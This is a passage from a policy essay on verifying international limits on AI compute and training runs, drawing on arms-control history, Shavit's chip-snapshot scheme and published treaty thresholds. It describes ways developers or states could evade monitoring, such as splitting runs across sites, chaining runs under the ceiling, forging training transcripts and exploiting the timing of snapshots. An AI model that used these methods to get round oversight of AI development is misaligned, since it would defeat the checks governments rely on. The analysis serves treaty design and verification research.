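Russia found two ways around the thresholds, one of which was to divide exercises up. For Zapad-2017, a joint exercise that September, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, which RUSI's *Zapad-2017* noted was just under the threshold for observers. The Helsinki Commission (2018), a US government body, reported suspicions among Western officials that the figure was deliberate. NATO (2017) put the real number at 60,000 to 70,000, and The Strategist's *Zapad 2017* put it at about 48,000.

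Russia's figure may still have been honest, given how it defined the exercise. In Business Insider's *Russia just finished the Zapad military exercises that freaked out NATO*, Dmitry Gorenburg, a researcher at CNA, said the figure was probably fairly accurate for Belarus and the nearby parts of Russia. He thought the trick was that Russia held many other official exercises nearby at the same time. The Vienna Document counts troops in a single exercise under a single command, so much of the disagreement was over what counted as one exercise.

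NATO was a party to the dispute, but its list of the troop numbers Russia announced is hard to dismiss. Russia never announced more than 12,700 troops for its main annual exercises from 2008 to 2017 in the western and southern parts of the country, where the document applies. In the Central and Eastern districts, which the document doesn't cover, it announced 100,000 troops in 2014 and 95,000 in 2015.

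States could also get around the rules by holding snap exercises. When the troops get no advance notice, the state only has to notify others as the exercise begins, and it need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. This exception exists so that armies can test their readiness. Russia used it routinely, holding 43 snap exercises between 2013 and 2017 by The Strategist's count, some involving up to 100,000 troops.

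The Vienna Document's system failed most seriously in early 2022. Russia stopped accepting inspections that January, citing COVID-19 (Graef 2025, *From crisis to strategy*). In February, the Baltic states invoked the document to ask Belarus about a coming exercise with Russian forces. Russia's ambassador replied on television that the numbers were below the notification limit, according to Wikipedia's *Vienna Document*. The Arms Control Association's *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations* puts the Russian force in Belarus at nearly 30,000 and says the exercises masked preparations for the invasion of Ukraine. Russia left the document's annual information exchange in March 2023 (Rosa-Hernández 2023, *How Russia’s retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security*).

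Russia refused inspections and gave evasive answers, which was a kind of warning, but the other states had no power to make it explain itself.

### What carries over to AI

A nuclear explosion can be detected from other countries because it shakes the ground there, but AI training has no comparable signature. Daley notes that data centres and their power supplies are visible, but satellites cannot distinguish training from inference. An AI agreement would therefore look more like safeguards than a test ban, and inspectors would start from the operator's records and check them on site. It would also share the weakness that was exposed in Iraq, because accurate records from declared data centres would not reveal hidden ones.

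AI is better suited to a threshold that inspectors can measure. The two ways of estimating training computation differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is less than the error that failing to correct for geology could introduce into an estimate of a nuclear test's yield. The error would probably be larger if a developer were trying to evade a treaty, but the measurement still looks manageable.

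Defining a single training run may be harder than measuring one. A developer could split a large run into stages at separate sites and declare each as a small run, much as Russia did with its exercises. Any exemption for urgent or unplanned runs would invite the same abuse as the exemption for snap exercises. Drafters could at least watch for declared numbers that repeatedly fall just under the threshold, as they did in NATO's list.

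Daley's test case for AI resembles the Vienna Document. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and monitors would check the declared runs. He considers this weaker than a cap on capability but still useful, because both countries could keep developing AI with less fear of surprise. The arrangement depends on neither country expecting a small lead to become permanent. A government that expected this would have little reason to warn its rival, just as Russia had little reason to be open about its troops in February 2022.

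The slow route from permitted to forbidden activity is the feature that carries over least well to AI. Iran would have needed about a year to get from its permitted stockpile to enough material for a weapon, and would probably have had to reconnect centrifuges in front of inspectors. A company can switch a cluster from serving customers to training a model without installing anything. Most of the warning time would have to come from the length of the training run, which was 90 days in the earlier example of 100,000 H100s. The IAEA estimates that extracting plutonium from used fuel and making it into weapon parts takes about as long. Inspectors who came once a year could miss the entire run unless the chips kept records that the owner could not alter.

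## Why counting holdings fits AI poorly, premise by premise

Launchers were worth counting because each superpower could judge much of the threat it faced from their number. Many people who write about AI agreements think a government would learn much less from a count of chips. Their case has five premises, some much stronger than others, and few authors use all five.

A thought experiment helps to test these premises. Two states, A and B, each own a million H100s, housed in similar buildings. State A uses all of its chips to serve customers, while State B uses all of its chips to train a successor to the best current model. At 40% of peak speed, State B will put about 3 × 10^27 FLOP into the new model in 90 days, roughly 30 times the 10^26 FLOP threshold that Grok-3 was the first to pass. An inspector who counts chips will report the same number for both states. Both can use the same equipment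 because, as Gan notes in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer all draw on the same chips.

### 1. A missile matters in its silo, while AI matters when it runs

A nuclear missile deters an attack without leaving its silo. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner. They call this value "binary" because what matters most is whether a state has the weapon at all. They say AI's value, like that of engines or electricity, is continuous and depends on how well the technology performs. State A would get no benefit from its million chips while they were switched off.

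Those idle chips would still give State A options, much as stored warheads did for the parties to New START. It could switch them back on and match State B's training run in 90 days. A state that started with nothing would first have to buy the chips and build a data centre, which State A has already done. Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows 12 months.

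Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this problem in their own proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. It would ban large training runs but let states keep their chips. If states instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues give up most of that warning time so that people can keep using existing AI models.

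Idle capacity may become more dangerous during a pause. Gan, an economist, models two countries that both stop developing more capable AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. One country starts six months behind the other. If it secretly resumes work on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it waits two years, it has 16 times as much computing power and needs only 5.7 months, although the gap in capability hasn't changed. The exact figures mean little because the scenario is assumed, but the mechanism is plausible. It is a reason to limit holdings, since a ceiling on total computing power would slow the growth that shortens the warning time.

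So the first premise correctly describes what chips contribute today, but it is misleading because that could change within months. An agreement would have to cover chips that are switched off, and Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors keep checking that they stay off.

Continuous value also helps anyone trying to count. If State A hid 10,000 chips, having about 1% more computing power than it declared would rarely matter, whereas a single hidden bomb in a country that is supposed to have none would matter enormously. Horowitz and Kahn make an exception for superintelligence, which might give whoever builds it first a lasting advantage. If so, a small hidden lead could be decisive, and a rough count would not be enough.

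### 2. The same chips can switch from permitted to forbidden work

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) illustrate this premise in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* with a model that could write a legal brief in the morning, draft a phishing campaign at noon and help design proteins in the evening, "with no inspectable change in inventory". Klyman and Piliero (2024) similarly argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that a system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve poison. In the thought experiment, State B could finish training on Tuesday and serve customers on Wednesday, and a visitor would see the same racks and cables on both days.

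The number of warheads on a missile couldn't be seen from outside either, so the superpowers negotiated the right to inspect up close. Scher and colleagues note that START I led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

Close-up measurement can also show what a chip is being used for, at least in the laboratory. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded its current in five-second samples. The chip trained and ran 17 language models and did 25 kinds of non-AI work, including idling. Software trained on these recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models not in its training data. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's weights, a step that inference doesn't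 include.

A probe like this could probably distinguish State A from State B, but it would not help with Dodge and Hochberg's example. Writing a brief and writing a phishing email are both inference, and the experiment did not test whether a probe could distinguish kinds of inference. To tell them apart, someone would have to look at what the model was asked or what it produced, which is far more intrusive than measuring a current.

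Inspection results also go out of date faster for chips than for warheads. A crew has to open a missile and work on it to change its load, so an inspection in March is a fair guide to what it will carry in April. State A could switch its chips to a different task within hours of an inspection.

The second premise is enough to rule out relying on a count alone. Inspectors might still be able to tell a permitted use from a forbidden one, and early evidence suggests they could tell training from inference.

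### 3. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing

An AI model can be copied, whereas a state that gives away ten missiles has ten fewer. Meta spent roughly two months training Llama 3.1 405B, producing a file of 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and would take about 11 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. A company that obtains a stolen model can offer it to customers at "negligible marginal cost", according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft.

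Suppose State B finishes its successor model and State A gets a copy. Both states now have the most capable model in the world. Each still has a million chips, and State A has done no training.

State A could steal its copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. State A might not have to steal anything, because many developers publish their weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced these "open-weight" models, and that researchers say this is narrowing its gap with the United States. Anyone with enough chips can run one without going through the developer. For example, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, ran the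 open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure to analyse an attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

Nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have downloaded it. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than their draft treaty would allow, and the weights of many were public. The draft limits how much further training anyone may do on these models, but doesn't try to stop people from running them.

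Every running copy still needs chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs at least 11 of them just to hold its weights at two bytes per weight. A state could run about 90,000 copies at once with a million of these chips, but only about 90 with a thousand. The number of chips therefore limits how many copies a state can run, even though it doesn't limit who has the file. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) relies on the same fact when it says that, under most plausible agreements, anyone who wanted to automate forbidden AI research would need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable enough model.

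How reassuring this is depends on the danger. A chip count measures something important if governments are worried about 90,000 AIs doing research day and night. But 11 chips might be enough to help one group with a biological weapon, and no ceiling on national holdings would be anywhere near that low.

A limit on training, like a limit on chips, would not have caught State A's acquisition of the new model, because State A trained nothing. The ease of copying is therefore not a reason to limit training instead of chips, though people often cite it as one. It is a reason to protect weights better and to act early, because Scher and colleagues point out that once a model exists that is dangerous merely to run, governments have to control inference as well as training.

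### 4. A fixed number of chips does more each year

Counting in H100-equivalents adjusts for faster chips but not for better training methods, which let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a ceiling of a million chips would have to drop to about 37,000 after three years to keep the same capability equally hard to reach.

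Missile counts also became a less reliable measure of military capability as missiles gained multiple warheads and better guidance. The distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of its power, so halving a warhead's distance from a hardened silo does as much to the silo as multiplying its explosive power by eight. Neither START I nor New START capped accuracy, yet both governments still thought the treaties worth having.

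The negotiators could deal with multiple warheads by counting them, because warheads are also physical objects. A better training method is an idea, perhaps a few pages of code, so there is no equivalent object to list in a database. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some AI research directly, which they admit they dislike but consider necessary.

The other difficulty is how fast AI changes. The superpowers took 19 years to get from SALT I's freeze on launchers to START I's limit on warheads. An AI agreement might be badly out of date after only three years without revision.

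This is probably the most serious of the five premises, but it is no reason to prefer a limit on use. Finke observes that a cap on training computation would not halt progress either, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. Any fixed limit on chips or FLOP becomes less effective over time. The practical answer is to let officials change the limit quickly. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately change a training threshold or the cluster size that requires monitoring if delay would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved it.

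### 5. A low ceiling on chips would hurt the civilian economy

Cutting a missile arsenal deprives civilians of almost nothing. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, treats the value of nuclear weapons as purely military. AI offers both military and economic advantages, and each gives states a reason to keep developing it. Civilian nuclear technology is a partial but fairly small exception to this contrast. Horowitz and Kahn put nuclear power at less than 10% of the world's energy.

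Suppose an agreement cut both states to 100,000 chips. State A would have to turn away about nine-tenths of its customers' requests, although it had never done anything the agreement was meant to prevent. State B could train a model with a tenth of the computation in 90 days, or carry out its original plan in 900 days. The ceiling would slow State B down, which might be worth a lot, but it would impose a heavy burden on State A.

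Uranium enrichment also has civilian uses, yet Iran kept to a cap on its centrifuges for a few years. If a state can accept a ceiling on dual-use equipment in one industry, it may be able to accept one in another.

A country can have nuclear power without enriching uranium. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, under which partners receive fuel and agree not to enrich their own. The closest equivalent for AI would be renting computing power from abroad. A small country might accept that, but the United States and China almost certainly wouldn't, because each would be relying on a rival for something its companies use every day.

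Enrichment also has a technical boundary. The Iran deal could forbid anything above 3.67% because power stations can run on uranium below that level and bombs can't use it. Klyman and Piliero are right that no similar line separates a peaceful chip from a dangerous one. But they overstate the contrast when they call plutonium extraction unique to bomb-making, since some civilian plants handle plutonium under IAEA safeguards.

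The economic objection is strong against a ceiling far below what states already own. It is much weaker against a ceiling slightly above current holdings, which would cost little at first and mainly limit growth. It barely applies to a requirement only to declare chips. These milder measures would also do less to prevent a dangerous training run, so governments would have to decide how much civilian use to give up for extra safety.

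### Opposite conclusions from the same premises

Klyman and Piliero conclude that states should limit behaviour. They cite the Outer Space Treaty, under which countries may develop powerful space technology but may not station nuclear weapons in space. They also approve of the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which governs how the two navies behave near each other and has lasted partly because it doesn't depend on the ships' equipment. The agreement requires advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres, and Klyman and Piliero suggest similar notice before large training runs. State B would then have to announce its plans, but State A would still need a way to check that the announcement was complete.

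Dodge and Hochberg start from much the same observations and reject arms control altogether. They call applying treaty-style counting and capping to AI a "category error" and say that computing time, weights and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped. (According to a note at the end, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing these claims, and the authors edited it.) Instead, they want the United States and its allies to deny China and other rivals AI inputs such as chips, manufacturing equipment and skilled people.

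This plan is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody can inspect computing power. To keep chips away from a rival, officials have to know where the chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg want controls to reach even the "chips already in the wild". Their own examples show how hard that is. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. If officials can trace chips well enough to deny them to China, they can probably trace them well enough to help verify a treaty, but otherwise China will still get some chips despite the controls.

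Dodge and Hochberg also make a political argument that doesn't depend on counting. They expect American courts to enforce a treaty at home while China's leadership ignores it. That would damage a limit on use as much as a limit on chips. It is a good reason to refuse any agreement that relies on trust, but a weaker reason to refuse one with intrusive inspections, which exist because governments expect each other to cheat.

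Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. They doubt that AI has any input that states can withhold as they withhold enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers already move them, and Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points to contrary evidence. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of nuclear exporters, has between six and 59 manufacturers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also sees a real parallel with nuclear material, but warns that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation for border detectors to pick up.

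Controls on chips are feasible for now because suppliers are concentrated, even if Horowitz and Kahn are right that this concentration won't last. Standards could make AI products safer in the meantime, but they would do little for State A if it mainly feared that State B was secretly training a much more capable model.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose another response in their chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). They think military and civilian AI are too intertwined for ordinary arms control, and suggest that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to keep the two distinguishable, for instance by requiring watermarks in military systems. This might help with AI weapons, but it wouldn't resolve the thought experiment, because State B's new model could be an entirely civilian product and still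 be what State A feared.

The premises can lead to many different policies because they establish only what a count of chips leaves out. Choosing a policy also requires a view on how dangerous advanced AI is and how much inspection rivals would tolerate. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and argues that the differences can make a comparison useful. They can show that a successful nuclear policy is unlikely to work for AI.

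A count of chips is useful but not sufficient. Suppose State A and State B agree to ban training runs above 10^28 FLOP. With a million H100s at 40% of peak speed, State B would need about 290 days to break the limit, and State A could work that out from an accurate count without knowing anything about State B's software. If they set the limit at 3 × 10^26 FLOP instead, State B could break it in about nine days, so State A would need some way to watch what the chips were doing.

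## Limits on training runs

The proposed flow limit for AI that researchers have worked out in the most detail is a ceiling on the total computation used to train a single model. Under such a ceiling, State A and State B could keep their million chips and use them for anything except a training run above the agreed size. Inspectors can measure computation fairly well, and more of it has usually produced a more capable model. It is harder to decide which computation counts as part of one model's training, and how long any fixed ceiling will stay useful.

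### Shavit's scheme for checking a run

Later proposals draw on the scheme in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In this scheme, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses it at random moments and copies the model weights in the chip's memory to the owner's storage. Developers spread a large model over many chips, so each copy holds only a fragment. The chip also records a *hash* of the fragment, a short code that in practice only those exact weights could produce. The timing has to be random because a developer who could predict the next snapshot would load harmless weights just before it.

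The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, containing the data in the order the chips processed them, the settings, and full copies of the weights saved at various points. When inspectors find a hash of model weights on a chip, the developer has to produce the transcript of the run that led to those weights. Inspectors test the transcript by re-running short stretches of training between two saved copies to see whether the first leads to the second. If the transcript is genuine, they can use it to work out how much computation the run used.

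A developer could try to forge a training history that ends in the right weights, and a government might use a great deal of computation to do so. Researchers have fooled earlier methods of checking training records. Shavit left the search for a provably secure method to others and suggested that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

Inspectors would also check a random sample of chips to confirm that the owner still has them and hasn't tampered with the logging. The sample can be small if the forbidden run is large. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly does a run of about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. Even with the chips at full speed, the run needs about 3,800 of them, nearly 4% of the total. Shavit calculates that if each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, inspectors need to examine about 770 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching the run.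 For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, they would need to examine about 24,000.

Shavit also estimated how many inspections the whole world would need, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching runs of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. At 1,000 inspections per person, that is 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate leaves out the staff and computing power needed to check the transcripts.

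A snapshot taken before a run passes the ceiling looks like one from a legal run, so Shavit's figures apply only to runs that reach twice the ceiling. To strictly enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to plan around 5 × 10^24 FLOP and examine about twice as many chips.

A bigger gap in 2023 was that AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell which chips were training a model and should be logging weights. Owners would therefore have to exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest. The power-cable experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp suggests inspectors may eventually be able to narrow this gap.

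### The thresholds in current proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements and found four that give actual thresholds. These are the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. Their numbers include all three kinds of limit:

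| Kind of limit | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: ban on training above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Flow: monitoring or licence above | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | none | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^25 FLOP (licence) |
| Flow: ban on post-training above | 10^23 FLOP | none | none | none |
| Capacity: ban on speeds above | none | none | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
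| Capacity: licence for speeds above | none | none | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Stock: monitoring of groups of chips above | 16 H100-equivalents | none | none | none |

The highest compute thresholds in the proposed bans are a thousand times the lowest. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B. That run would have been illegal under either of the two bans with lower thresholds and would have required a licence under the other two.

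Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and they think the harm from setting the limit too high would be enormous. Their limit is just below the amount of computation used to train some well-known models. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors could prove that a developer stayed below a limit, this wouldn't show whether the limit addresses the danger that worried governments.

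Miotti and colleagues, like Aguirre, back up their flow limits on training compute with capacity limits on cluster speed. Miotti and colleagues cap speed at 10^19 FLOP/s. A cluster running at that speed would perform only about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year and would need a little over three years to reach the flow limit of 10^27 FLOP, so the speed cap is the tighter limit for any shorter run. Aguirre's speed cap is ten times higher. A cluster at that speed would reach 10^27 FLOP in 116 days, so the flow limit is the tighter one for any longer run.

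The chip count in the treaty by Scher and colleagues applies to groups of chips outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of peak speed, they would need about five years to reach the 10^24 FLOP threshold for the ban, so breaking the ban with one such group is impractical. But they would pass the 10^22 FLOP threshold for monitoring in 18 days, and ten linked groups could reach the ban threshold in six months.

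### What counts as one run

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP. A developer does a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, saves the weights and declares the run finished. The next run starts from those weights and adds another 4 × 10^24, and a third does the same. Each run uses 40% of the permitted amount, but together they amount to one banned run, because the final model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

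Shavit foresaw this trick and proposed that every run start from random weights, generated by a known method from a short starting number. Inspectors could regenerate those weights to confirm that they did not come from an earlier run. This works for training from scratch, but a strict rule about random starts would also ban *fine-tuning*, the common practice of training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

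It is simpler to attach the total to the model:

computation behind a model = computation behind the weights it started from + all training since

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 3 × 10^24, for a legal total of 9 × 10^24. If a second company then adds 2 × 10^24 to that model, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and the second company breaks the limit, although it did the least training of the three developers. The limit has to count all earlier training, even if that may seem unfair, because otherwise a group of companies could do together what none of them may do alone.

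Cumulative counting requires a reliable history for every set of weights. Stolen or anonymously published weights may not have one. Inspectors could treat a model of unknown origin as already over the limit, which would give developers a reason to keep good records.

Developers could also split a run across sites. A site with 1,000 H100s performs about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of peak speed, so four such sites working on one model would pass 10^25 FLOP even though each performed less than a third of that. Shavit's scheme can handle this if all four sites are monitored, because their snapshots should lead back to the same transcript. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that a government that wanted to cheat would spread out its training in this way, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data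 centres.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a check they call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed performs about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. It would have to account for 68% of that to rule out a secret run of 10^25 FLOP. Over a full year it would have to account for 92%, because unexplained computation accumulates.

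Cumulative counting doesn't settle every case. A developer might train one large model and use its answers as training examples for a second. If the computation behind the first model doesn't count towards the second, the second will be recorded as using less computation than it really took. If it does count, anyone who trains on text from the internet may be over the limit without knowing it, since much of that text now comes from AI models. Drafters would probably have to count the first model's computation only when a developer deliberately trains on its answers.

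A ceiling on the computation used to train each model does not limit how much research a company does, because failed experiments don't count towards it. A company could train 100 separate models at 10^24 FLOP each and keep the best. It would use 10^26 FLOP in all, yet stay well within a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP per model. Some proposals would limit research by also capping the share of computing power that goes to it.

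### How efficiency gains wear down a fixed ceiling

What the company learned from those 100 experiments could make the ceiling less effective. If training efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a result that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10^24 in a year and 1.1 × 10^24 in two. After two years, a ceiling still set at 10^25 FLOP would permit models that would take 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train today.

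The threefold rate is an estimate from past progress, and new data suggest that progress in at least one part of training has sped up. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called *pretraining*. *Post-training* covers everything afterwards, mainly fine-tuning and *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that scored well. Researchers track pretraining by *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity* is a closely related measure, and lower is better for both.

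In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal record of its models' pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a paper for the AI evaluation organisation METR, analyses the figures. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

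The figures can't show how quickly the computation needed for a fixed result is shrinking, because loss also falls when a developer trains with more chips or more data. The break may also have a less dramatic explanation. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, ordinary human research could have produced the jump, and the improvement need not continue at the same rate. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, only that other explanations should have to be more convincing than this one.

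In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a further doubt from the philosopher Toby Ord, who suggests that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

Even if gw is right, the episode counts against a ceiling that falls on a fixed schedule. Two years of research can apparently reach the models within a few months, so officials who had planned for steady progress would have set the ceiling too low for part of the quiet period and too high after the jump.

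A low ceiling may go out of date more slowly than a high one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new training methods help large runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes a 10^20 FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. Developers limited to runs below 10^24 FLOP would gain less from such techniques and might never notice some of them. This argument for a low ceiling is untested.

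### Gains after pretraining

Pretraining also accounts for only part of a model's capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but differ little in pretraining, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and also attributed it to reasoning models.

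Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much open-weight models would have improved without better pretraining. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and uses an index that combines many capability tests. Scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equally good pretraining, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models as a group. So about half of the progress would have continued even if pretraining had not improved, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

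These findings are most damaging to a proposal to limit pretraining loss itself. When OpenAI released its figures, Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare models and to set shared safety standards. Each company could commit not to go below an agreed perplexity until it could better understand and monitor its models. Because such a limit applies to the result of pretraining, a developer could not get around it by using a more efficient method, as it could with a ceiling on FLOP.

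Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it does not account for reinforcement learning. Lorica sums up the objections by saying that companies under such a limit would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, despite its own safety problems, and could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Ivanov estimates that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the open-weight results apply to the leading companies. They might not, since a company that could no longer improve its pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

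Companies could also cheat on the perplexity measure. Ivanov notes that a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinitely bad perplexity but could be extremely capable. A real developer would find a subtler way to cheat. Mowshowitz adds that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies because they depend on the training data and on how each company divides text into tokens.

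A ceiling on total FLOP can cover reinforcement learning if the treaty defines training broadly enough. A treaty that counted only weight updates would leave out the inference a model runs to generate attempts at a task, which made up almost all of the computation in AlphaGo Zero's training.

Reinforcement learning also makes Shavit's checks harder. One defence against forged transcripts is to have developers lodge a hash of their training data before training begins, so that they can't invent data afterwards to fit a snapshot. But in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its data during training, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the defence to that case.

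### Lower ceilings, post-training caps and limits on research

The most direct response to efficiency gains is to keep lowering the ceiling. In the earlier example, it would fall from 10^25 FLOP to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. Officials would need to know how far to lower it, and pretraining loss may be more useful for this than as a limit itself. If developers reported each model's loss and training computation, officials could see how much less computation was now needed to reach a given loss. They could combine this with capability tests to account for gains in post-training. A company would still have some incentive to make its figures look worse, but less than if passing a certain score were illegal.

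Each cut to the ceiling also makes it harder to enforce. In Shavit's example, inspectors looking for runs of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would have to examine about 6,900 of the company's 100,000 chips each year, nine times as many as before. Smaller runs also fit into smaller buildings, which are easier to hide.

Post-training needs a separate limit because so many capable models already exist. Llama 3.1 405B's original training exceeded both the 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP limits, so a rule that only counted cumulative compute would forbid even a trivial adjustment to it. Scher and colleagues propose banning post-training above 10^23 FLOP, which would allow adjustments using up to about 0.3% of the model's original training compute. That allowance also has to be cumulative, or a developer could use it repeatedly. Miotti and colleagues would instead require a licence for changes that make a model more capable,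 however much compute they take. This targets the danger more directly, but somebody has to decide whether a change has made a model more capable, and the developer may not know until after making it.

Scher and colleagues would go further and restrict some research into better training methods, along with research that could help states evade inspection. They propose legal prohibitions, backed by interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors could not rely on measuring computation to detect this research, because sixteen unmonitored H100s could do an experiment of 10^21 FLOP in under two days, and some ideas need no experiment. A ban on this research would also affect universities and ordinary software companies, which a ceiling on very large runs does not.

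Without such restrictions, the ceiling has to keep falling. A ceiling that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell by two-thirds each year would reach 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years. By then, a group of 16 H100s, small enough to escape monitoring under the same treaty, could exceed it in 18 days.

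## Limits on inference and on how computing power is divided

Under a ceiling on training runs, a state may still run finished models on as many chips as it likes, and a company may still spend most of its computing power on small experiments. Three kinds of rule could restrict these activities, and discussions often run them together:

- An *inference-only rule* allows monitored chips to run models from an approved list and forbids them to train anything.
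- An *inference volume cap* limits how much output models may produce in a given period, or how many copies of a model may run at once.
- A *compute share rule* limits the fraction of computing power that may go to AI research.

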